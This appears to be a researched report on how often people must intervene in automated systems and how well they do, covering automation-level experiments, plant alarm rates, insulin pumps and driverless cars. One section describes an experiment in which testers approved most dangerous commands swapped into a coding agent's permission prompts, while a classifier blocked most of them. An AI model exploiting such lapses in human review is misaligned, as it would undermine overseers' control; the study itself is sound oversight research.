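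Results from such sessions are hard to apply to machines that rarely fail. With a neglect time of 100 hours and an interaction time of 82 seconds, the basic fan-out formula gives more than 4,000 aircraft per person, which no half-hour session could test. Participants who expect trouble every few minutes also have good reason to keep looking, yet they still left problems unnoticed for four minutes on average. Someone who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks might well take longer to notice a problem.

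The longest shifts at the OFFSET exercise lasted only three and a half hours. One commander reported physical fatigue towards the end of shifts that ran over three hours. None of these studies could show how supervisors change over months of working with the same machines, as they learn which warnings to ignore and perhaps come to trust the machines too much.

Both of the main simulator experiments also used vehicles that worked independently, so a problem with one did not affect the others. In real swarms, vehicles can interfere with one another. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) describes the difficulty of launching up to 250 vehicles from a small area without their blocking one another. Radio network failures at the final exercise were a worse problem, because the team had to restart every vehicle each time the network restarted.

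When vehicles can block each other, the need for help can grow faster than the fleet. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, while 100 vehicles form 4,950. If every pair were equally likely to cause a blockage, the larger fleet would have 110 times as many blockages as the smaller one. Keeping vehicles apart should prevent most of them, but a test with vehicles that can't block each other would not measure how many the supervisor still had to resolve.

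## Experiments on whether people step in when they should

When a machine needs help less often, its supervisor may miss a larger share of the cases where it does. Suppose a machine needs help 100 times a month and its supervisor misses 5 per cent of those cases, or 5 in total. A better version needs help only 20 times, but the supervisor is now out of practice and misses 30 per cent, or 6 in total. With a fifth as many cases, the number of misses rises only if the miss rate grows more than fivefold. The miss rate could grow because supervisors pay less attention when little happens, trust the machine more after each success, and lose track of what it is doing when they have nothing to do.

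### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic case for expecting supervisors of good machines to perform badly. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them by automating every task they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

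People are bad at monitoring machines. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

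A plant installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so a supervisor cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could tell good ones from bad.

Taking over is also hard because operators' physical skills and their knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use. Skilled operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have had those skills.

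Operators also need a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information. The plant is probably also behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual but may have less.

Her last irony is the most relevant to intervention rates. The most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on training, because frequent alarms give operators practice in controlling the plant and thinking about it. She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, giving them time on a simulator. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because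 they would stop trusting it.

At one automated plant Bainbridge knew, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. The plant didn't need those interventions, though they may have helped to preserve the operators' skills. Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and from experience of industry. Her argument gives good reason to expect operators to miss a larger share of the necessary interventions, but it does not establish how much larger, or whether the total number missed rises.

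### Trust and lost awareness

Trust that grows with experience is partly reasonable. If a controller fails once in every 100 runs on average, an operator has less than a 1 per cent chance of watching 500 runs without seeing a failure, so a clean record of that length rules out a controller that poor. But it is weak evidence for telling better controllers apart. The chance of a clean record is 61 per cent for a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs and over 99 per cent for one that fails once in 100,000, although the first fails a hundred times as often.

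Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe what can happen when people trust automation too much. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit without setting the wing flaps and slats correctly. They relied on an automatic warning to catch such a mistake, but the warning system had failed, which is the alarm problem Bainbridge described, and nobody checked by hand. Only one person on board survived.

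Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley mention a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, leaving the pilot unaware of the problem and of the need to intervene. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automation could hide failures in this way and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

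The pilot lacked what researchers call "situation awareness," an understanding of what a system is doing and what it will probably do next. Researchers can measure it by freezing a simulation without warning and asking people about its current state.

### Ten levels of automation in one task

In 1997 Kaber and Endsley reported an experiment that compared ten levels of automation on the same task. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the deadline. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to plan.

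The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both performed each of four functions. The person alone monitored the screen at level 1, the computer alone did it at level 10, and they shared the job at the levels in between. The other three functions were as follows.

| Level | Proposes plans | Selects a plan | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Person | Person | Both |
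| 3 | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7 | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8 | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students each did four ten-minute trials. In two of these, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for questions about situation awareness.

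While the automation worked, people dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also proposed plans. The most boxes reached the deadline under manual control, and the fewest at levels 7 and 8.

After a failure, people recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been working at level 3 or 8, even though level 3 was one of the best levels in normal running. At both levels, people could line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think people were concentrating on future boxes and so overlooked the failure in front of them.

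Loss of awareness does not explain this pattern well. People understood the state of the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select plans by themselves, than at the lower levels. At level 8 they understood the task well but recovered poorly, although the experimenters measured understanding and recovery in separate trials. Having less to do may have given people more time to look at the screen. Bainbridge's operators, by contrast, had so little to do that they stopped looking.

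*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, appears to describe the same experiment. It concludes that people benefit most when a computer carries out the actions, but only while the computer works. When it fails, people who have not been carrying out the actions themselves recover less well. For a designer, therefore, which function to automate matters more than the level number.

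The failures took up three minutes of every ten, so they were not rare. The students were also busy throughout, so the experiment could not test how attention changes after half an hour or a month with little to do. It gives better evidence about how people take over from a machine than about whether they notice that a machine they trust has failed.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues statistically combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A degree was higher if the computer did more of a given function, or if it also took over later functions such as choosing and carrying out actions. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of the results.

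The comparison used a rank correlation, which runs from +1 to −1. For performance, +1 means it always improved as automation increased, −1 means it always got worse, and 0 means it showed no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
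| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve normal performance and worsen recovery. The effect on workload was weaker and less consistent. Reported workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no trend in four. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and was unaffected in four.

These figures measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far, so a correlation of −0.34 does not mean people missed 34 per cent more failures. The method also treated statistically non-significant differences as ties, which may have hidden real effects in small experiments.

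Most of the harm seemed to occur at the point on the scale where automation goes from analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average correlation rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people stay aware of what is happening. If they are right, recovery could suffer as soon as a machine starts to recommend actions, even if it has no authority to carry them out.

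The −0.90 is less reliable than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery and both shared authors with the meta-analysis. The boundary may well be real, but there is little evidence for its exact position. Onnasch and colleagues also found no middle level without drawbacks, since each step up seemed to add some risk. They advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern.

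### Do the results hold in a control room?

Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task in a few hours at most. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four offer little support for the general pattern, since more automation improved normal performance in one, worsened it in another and had no effect in the other two.

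This is a fair objection to applying the averages to professional work. It is weaker as evidence against the claim that recovery suffers, because only one of the four experiments measured recovery. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no effect, but one experiment is not enough to settle the dispute.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four earlier studies of simulated nuclear plants, two of them exploratory. In the first exploratory study, automation ran the plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases, which process experts then examined closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

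The second exploratory study undermined the idea of a level of automation. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that sorting from records of what the automatic devices did. They counted actions, added up durations and treated each type of device separately, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula. Someone comparing intervention rates between "more automated" and "less automated" plants would face the same difficulty.

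The other two studies varied how much a computer helped people follow operating procedures. In one, automation made normal work more efficient but had no detectable effect on handling of failures, awareness or workload. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the system. In the other, reported by Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed crews worked in a simulator of a complete plant. The crews' awareness increased with automation, but their workload and handling of failures did not detectably change.

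Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the 2014 result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their most important objection is that the experimenters varied the automation of a system that guided crews through procedures, but the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The guidance system kept working, so it is hardly surprising that crews with more guidance coped at least as well.

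The measure of awareness was doubtful too. It relied on asking crews which plant readings were important, but a crew in an emergency needs to know what the readings are. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure normal performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did fit the trade-off, since the crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

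Wickens and colleagues seem right about the valve. The nuclear results are good evidence that procedural automation need not make professional crews worse at handling faults in a plant. But they don't show how those crews would respond to a wrong instruction from the automation, which is the case that worries Bainbridge. The laboratory results cover failures of the automation, but mostly with students, simple tasks and frequent failures. Licensed crews also train regularly and work together, so they may already have much of the protection that Bainbridge recommended. If so, their good performance would be compatible with her argument.

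Researchers also disagree about whether the scales are worth refining. David Kaber, who had run the experiment with the moving boxes, conceded by 2018 that studies of automation levels gave inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he still wanted to keep the levels because they were handy and designers had nothing better, and he called for more detailed versions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also thought that changes to the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers had had 65 years to show that the idea worked, and that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. Their own data are a good reason not to predict a control room's miss rate from a level number, but give no reason to assume that the rate is low.

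### A dangerous command among routine ones

In all these experiments, automation took work away from people. AI coding agents can create the opposite problem by asking for approval very often. Claude Code, an agent from the US company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, a form of management by consent, it shows a permission prompt before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use these prompts.

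A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

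Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, which looks for destructive or irreversible actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so the rest of the comparison can be calculated.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
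| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people rarely caught commands that the check missed. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked and only 5 per cent of those it allowed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check stopped alone. The overlap is uncertain, though, because people refused only six of the commands that the check allowed, and a person who saw only difficult cases might look at them more carefully.

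Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the experimenters randomised when that command appeared, some of the decline could reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

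Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, even though the refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. The testers were probably thinking about their coding task from the start and treating the prompts as an obstacle to it.

Anthropic was testing its own product and announced the results while making the check the default for many customers. The setting may also have made people careless, since they had no code of their own to lose, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 89 per cent applies to a chosen set of dangerous commands and does not reflect how often the check blocks safe ones, so a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too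 large to be explained by small flaws in the design.

The experiment adds a second reason people fail to intervene. Bainbridge's operator misses a fault because nothing has needed attention for a long time, whereas a tester misses a dangerous command because permission prompts appear constantly and approving them is nearly always right. If one prompt in 50 is dangerous, a person who approves everything without reading is right 98 per cent of the time. In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those prompts are presumably harmless.

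In both routes, cases needing a correction are rare among everything the person sees. Cutting the number of prompts could therefore help or hurt, depending on which prompts are removed. Suppose an agent shows 200 prompts a day, 2 of them dangerous, and its developers remove 180. If they remove only safe prompts, a tenth of the remaining 20 deserve a refusal, and the user has more reason to read them. If they remove prompts at random, on average only 1 in 100 of those remaining is dangerous, as before, and the agent may run some dangerous commands without asking anyone.

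In the experiment, all 1,053 dangerous commands produced a request and should have been refused. An ordinary log would show 1,053 human decisions, but 910 of them were mistakes. The request rate and the response rate were both 100%, so neither would have revealed that the review was failing.

### Fifteen seconds to veto

The stakes were much higher in the Patriot missile shootings of 2003, when operators had about 15 seconds to veto each launch and did not. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* treats the shootings as a case of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. In laboratory work that the review cites, people were likely to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system was unreliable. Operators in combat are also under more stress than people in a laboratory.

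Trust was probably only part of the problem. Given the faulty displays and poor training, even a sceptical operator might have failed to recognise a friendly aircraft. Bainbridge's plant operators wanted at least 15 minutes to learn what a process was doing before running it by hand. A Patriot operator who did not already understand the situation had 15 seconds to work it out, decide that the computer was wrong and act.

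Management by exception made the operator's hesitation more dangerous. Cummings and colleagues accept that this mode can suit an emergency such as shutting down a reactor close to a critical state, where action is urgent and the right response is fairly clear. They consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is highly uncertain and an enemy may be trying to mislead the system. Under management by consent, a confused Patriot operator who did nothing would not have launched a missile. But the same hesitation could have let a real enemy missile through. Requiring consent would therefore have changed which mistake killed people without helping the operator tell real threats from false ones.

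## Operating records from process plants and automated insulin pumps

Simulator sessions last a few hours, but refineries, chemical plants and insulin pumps run day and night for years, and their logs show how often they require human attention. In plants, this depends heavily on alarm design, even when the automation stays the same. Pumps allow a more direct test of automation's effect, because in one trial the same people used two generations of automation.

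### From control loop to shift supervisor

In a process plant, automatic control loops hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near their targets. An operator in a control room sets the targets and watches the displays. When a reading passes a limit, an alarm alerts the operator. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, stresses that operators need time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. If they don't respond in time, a separate safety system may shut the equipment down. A shift supervisor handles problems that operators can't solve or that affect several parts of the plant.

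Suppose five operators each receive 12 alarms an hour and refer one in 20 to their supervisor, who then receives three referrals an hour. If a power failure gives each operator 50 alarms in ten minutes, and they refer one in ten because the situation is unfamiliar, the supervisor receives 25 referrals in those ten minutes.

An alarm log records only requests for intervention. Operators may ignore some alarms and make some adjustments that no alarm prompted, so a plant's alarm rate may be well above or well below its intervention rate.

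### What the guidance allows

Alarm-rate targets usually come from two documents. *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191, 2024) is the fourth edition of a guide that EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published in 1999. *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA-18.2, 2016) is a standard from ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, and the edition listed as current is ten years old. Emerson, which makes control systems, hosts an article with a table of typical targets based mainly on the EEMUA guidance.

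| Measure, for each operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 10 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms come faster than the operator can deal with them. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of when a flood starts, and counts it as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ABB, another maker of control systems, cites a benchmark of less than one alarm every ten minutes during steady running, and a limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

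These numbers are conventions more than measured human limits. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that published guidance treats 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, but adds that such targets need more research on human performance. At that rate, an operator would reach the 70 per cent limit on working time if each alarm took three and a half minutes to resolve. Many alarms probably take less time, and a few take much more.

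Actual alarm rates have often been far higher than EEMUA recommends. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that following the recommendations may in practice mean cutting the number of alarms by an order of magnitude. Taken literally, that implies somewhere between 60 and 120 alarms an hour for each operator at the sites concerned. This is a rough inference from a remark about typical sites, but small errors could not explain so wide a gap.

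### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes, compared with a limit of ten. HSE recommends its report on the explosion and fires as background reading on alarm handling.

The same 275 alarms barely affect a long-term average. They come to about 138 per operator, less than half the 288 that the table allows in a day, and over a 30-day month they add fewer than five a day to each operator's average. The refinery had been unstable for hours before the explosion, so its true count for the day was certainly higher, but a manager who looked only at monthly averages could have missed the worst 11 minutes.

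Even the target of one per cent of time in alarm flood allows just over seven hours of it in a 30-day month. Among the measures in the table, only the limit on alarms in any ten minutes would be sure to reveal a single short flood.

Alarm floods occur because engineers usually set up alarms one at a time, but a single fault can trip many of them. If a compressor stops, alarms for low flow, low pressure and low temperature may all go off downstream within seconds, and each alarm is correct. A power cut that stops many driverless cars similarly causes many requests for help at once.

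### Fewer alarms from the same plant

Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm set at 80 per cent full, and the level drifts between 79 and 81 per cent, rising past the limit every two minutes. The operator gets 30 alarms an hour from this tank alone, well over the target for all of the operator's alarms combined. If engineers change the alarm so that it resets only when the level falls below 78 per cent, the operator gets only one alarm. This change doesn't affect the control loop's capability or how much attention the tank needs.

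Repeating alarms of this kind can also make the records hard to use. Hills compared two companies' alarm data with industry standards and found that high-frequency alarms corrupted the performance measurements.

Engineers could also silence the same tank's alarm by raising its limit to 90 per cent, but this would leave the operator less time to act. If the level starts to rise by one percentage point a minute, an alarm at 80 per cent gives the operator 20 minutes before the tank overflows, and an alarm at 90 per cent gives only ten. Both changes look the same in a monthly count, even though the first removes requests that nobody needed and the second makes a missed intervention more likely.

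Removing unnecessary alarms also does little about floods. According to a post on the ISA blog, a one-off review of alarm settings can lower the average alarm rate but gives the operator no help "when he needs it the most". Floods require software that responds to the state of the plant, for example by showing the compressor failure and hiding the low-flow alarms that follow from it. This is risky because one of the hidden alarms may have a different cause.

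A fall in a plant's alarm rate is therefore poor evidence that its automation has improved. Comparisons between plants are even weaker evidence. Two plants with identical control loops could have alarm rates that differ tenfold because engineers reviewed the settings at only one of them.

### How an insulin pump hands control back

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin of their own, so they must take it in doses that match their food, exercise and sleep. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, and too much can lower it dangerously. A hybrid closed-loop pump automates part of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to raise, lower or stop the pump's background flow of insulin. The wearer is both the patient and the supervisor, and has to supervise the pump while working, driving or asleep.

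The first commercial system of this kind was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, approved in the United States in 2016. The company's *About Auto Mode* tells wearers that they must still enter the carbohydrates they eat and take blood readings to calibrate the sensor. They must also replace the sensor about once a week.

The pump can switch itself out of its automatic mode, which Medtronic calls Auto Mode. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023), a US regulator's review of the successor model, the pump switches to a fixed rate of insulin, chosen to be safe for that patient, if the sensor data are inadequate or if it has been delivering its minimum or maximum amount for too long. If the problem clears within 90 minutes, automatic control resumes. Otherwise the pump goes to manual mode, and the wearer has to manage the dosing. Medtronic's *MiniMed 770G system Frequently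 asked questions (FAQ)*, on an intermediate model, warns that wearers who don't calibrate when asked will also lose Auto Mode.

The number of these exits depends on the rules as well as the faults. If faults lasted anywhere from zero to 120 minutes with equal probability, a quarter of them would outlast the 90-minute limit and cause an exit. Shortening the limit to 60 minutes would double the number of exits, because half of the faults would outlast it.

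### The 670G and its successor

The successor, the MiniMed 780G, can deliver an extra dose to correct high glucose without the wearer's approval. It also lets wearers choose a lower glucose target, and Medtronic adjusted its safeguards to reduce exits from automatic mode. According to The Hospitalist, the newer system does not leave automatic mode because of high glucose, even above 300 mg/dL (the desirable range is 70 to 180). Timothy Bailey, a diabetes researcher, told Medscape Medical News that regulators had originally seen exits as a safety feature, and that "the new system was allowed to have fewer rules". The system therefore became more autonomous partly because it was permitted to do more on its own.

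The FLAIR trial compared the two generations directly. *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults* (2021) reports that 113 people aged 14 to 29 enrolled and used each system for 12 weeks, in random order. Cai, in *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms*, notes that participants used the same pump and sensor in both periods and only the algorithm changed. Because each participant used both systems, differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out.

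| | Before the trial | 670G | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in automatic mode | – | 75% | 86% |
| Time with glucose in range | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Daytime with glucose above range | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Time with glucose below 54 mg/dL | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |

The time participants spent out of automatic mode fell from six hours a day to less than three and a half, and their glucose stayed in the target range for about an hour more each day. Boughton and Hovorka (2021) report in *New closed-loop insulin systems* that the newer algorithm also produced fewer alerts and fewer exits from automatic mode. In *Lived experience of advanced hybrid closed-loop versus hybrid closed-loop*, the participants also reported less emotional and practical burden.

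Of the evidence from both fields, this trial comes closest to changing only the automation, but it changed the automatic corrections, the choice of targets and the rules for exits together. Looser rules alone would reduce exits, just as a different reset point reduces alarms from a tank. But if most of the old exits had been necessary, removing them should have done some harm. Instead, glucose control improved and dangerous lows did not increase, which suggests that many of the 670G's handovers were unnecessary.

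The automatic corrections only slightly reduced the amount of insulin that wearers dosed themselves. McDermid (2020), in *FLAIR*, reports that participants used about 50 units of insulin a day with the 670G, 49 per cent of it in separate doses instead of the background flow. With the newer algorithm, they used 55 units, 64 per cent of them in separate doses, and the pump's automatic corrections supplied 36 per cent of the insulin in those doses. By these averages, the doses that wearers started themselves fell from about 24.5 units a day to 22.5. The pump mostly added corrections of its own, some of which made up for meals that the young participants had forgotten to enter.

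### Exits and alarms in everyday use

Exits can also become less frequent as people learn to use the system. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents new to such a system averaged 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. They kept the same type of system, although the clinic adjusted their dose settings. A study that compared people before and after an upgrade might attribute this kind of improvement to the new pump. FLAIR reduced that risk by randomizing the order in which participants used the systems.

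Boughton and Hovorka cite a study in which a third of 670G users stopped using Auto Mode within a year, partly because of calibrations, alarms and the effort of avoiding exits. Endocrine Society (2019) reported that nearly a fifth of first-time users in another study had stopped, mainly because of the system's technical demands. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, young users of hybrid pumps spent 78 per cent of their time in automatic mode at four weeks and 63 per cent at six months. People who abandon automatic mode have no more exits from it, so the number of exits per week can fall because frustrated users have stopped using it. Exits per hour of automatic operation would be a fairer measure.

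Records of the 780G look much better. In its main US trial, participants spent 95 per cent of the time in automatic mode and had 1.3 exits a week, according to The Hospitalist, and they started 29 per cent of these themselves. But the investigators expected participants to use automatic mode throughout and, as FDA notes, to return to it as soon as possible after an exit. Everyday users have no such instructions. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* (Elbarbary and Ismail, 2023) reports about one exit a week among 107 everyday users, who chose about half of these exits themselves.

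The largest set of records covers about 36,000 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa who used the 780G with a newer sensor that needs no calibration. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop* reports that they spent over 90 per cent of the time in automatic mode and had 0.1 exits a day, or about one every ten days. The newer sensor may account for some of these results, so they cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone.

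The newer sensor probably saved people more work than the fall in exits did. Boughton and Hovorka put the number of finger-prick blood tests with the older sensor at four to six a day for the 670G and about four for the 780G. With the newer sensor, 780G users took about one a day, or some 20 fewer a week. Someone who eats three meals a day still has to enter 21 meals a week, so exits are now a small part of the wearer's work.

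Automated pumps may also produce more alarms than simpler equipment. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, 2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Some used only a glucose sensor, some a sensor with a pump in manual mode, and some an automated pump on most days.

| | Sensor only | Manual pump | Automated pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
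| Often or always ignore alarms | 20% | 28% | 36% |

An automated pump has more parts that can fail, and it issues extra warnings when it changes mode. One episode of high glucose may also set off alarms on the pump, a phone and a watch, each of which needs a response. The automation takes over some decisions but adds requests, and people seem to cope by ignoring more of these requests.

The survey can't show that automation caused the difference. Only 18 per cent of the people invited responded, and people who have more trouble controlling their glucose may be more likely to choose an automated pump. The survey doesn't conflict with FLAIR, because it doesn't compare generations of pump, and a newer pump can produce fewer alerts than its predecessor but still more than a sensor alone.

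### Pumps that need no meal announcements

Entering meals is the largest regular task left to users. It is hard to automate because injected insulin acts slowly, so a pump that waits for glucose to rise after a meal delivers insulin too late. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review from July 2026, calls detecting unannounced meals one of the most complex challenges in the field. In 2021, Boughton and Hovorka wrote that attempts to simplify or remove meal entries had worsened glucose control.

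Some newer results are more encouraging. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents used an open-source system in three ways, for three days each. They counted carbohydrates, announced meals without counting, or announced nothing. Average time in range was about 80 to 83 per cent in all three periods. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05 per cent with carbohydrate counting and zero with the other two methods. At three meals a day, dropping the announcements saved each person nine entries over three days, with no clear loss of glucose control. But the trial was too small to detect modest differences, and life is more regular at a camp than at home.

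A trial in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* also measured workload. It gave 26 adults on dialysis a fully automated system for 20 days and their usual insulin treatment for another 20. Time in range was 52.8 per cent with the automated system and 37.7 per cent with usual treatment. Time below range was also slightly lower with the automated system, and most participants spent less time managing their diabetes. Because the comparison was with conventional treatment and a glucose sensor whose readings the patients couldn't see, the trial doesn't show what a person would gain or lose by moving from a hybrid pump to a fully automated one. The one episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running.

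Wearers of such systems can still intervene. In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, 24 adolescents whose long-term glucose levels were above target used a pump that needs no meal entries. Its optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings make the algorithm more or less aggressive, but the investigators told participants not to use them routinely. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, a protocol published in May 2026, describes a planned 26-week test of the same software in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes.

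How well a fully automated pump has to perform depends on what its wearer would otherwise do. Someone who counts carbohydrates accurately at every meal may well have less work but somewhat worse glucose control if they stop announcing meals. A teenager who forgets half of the entries already misses about ten needed interventions a week, so a pump that needs no meal entries could improve control as well as reduce work.

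## Operating records from driverless vehicles

The people who help driverless taxis usually work in an office and learn of a problem when the car reports it. Their employers log these exchanges but publish almost none of the totals. Most of the older public figures come from test cars with a driver ready to take the wheel.

### Takeovers, advice and remote driving

People intervene in self-driving vehicles in three main ways:

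- In a takeover, a safety driver sitting in the vehicle takes the controls, usually without any request from the software.
- In remote advice, someone elsewhere answers a question or suggests a path, and the software goes on driving.
- In remote driving, someone elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time.

Counts of safety-driver takeovers and of requests for remote advice aren't interchangeable, because the two kinds of intervention deal with different problems. A safety driver can prevent a crash that is a second away. Remote advice takes several seconds, so it suits a car that has stopped at a confusing road closure. Suppose that in 20,000 miles a car meets 100 such closures and once drifts towards a parked lorry. If a safety driver deals with all of these, the company will log 101 takeovers. If it then removes the driver without changing the software, it will log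 100 requests for advice and no takeovers, and the drift will end in a late correction or a collision.

Companies also differ in whether remote staff may drive a vehicle or only give advice. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora's staff cannot drive its lorries. Tesla replied that it allows remote driving as a last resort, so that a badly placed car need not wait for someone to reach it. An operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph.

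Waymo, which says it has no remote drivers, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo said nobody had yet used the tool outside training. Its agents did, however, give advice every day.

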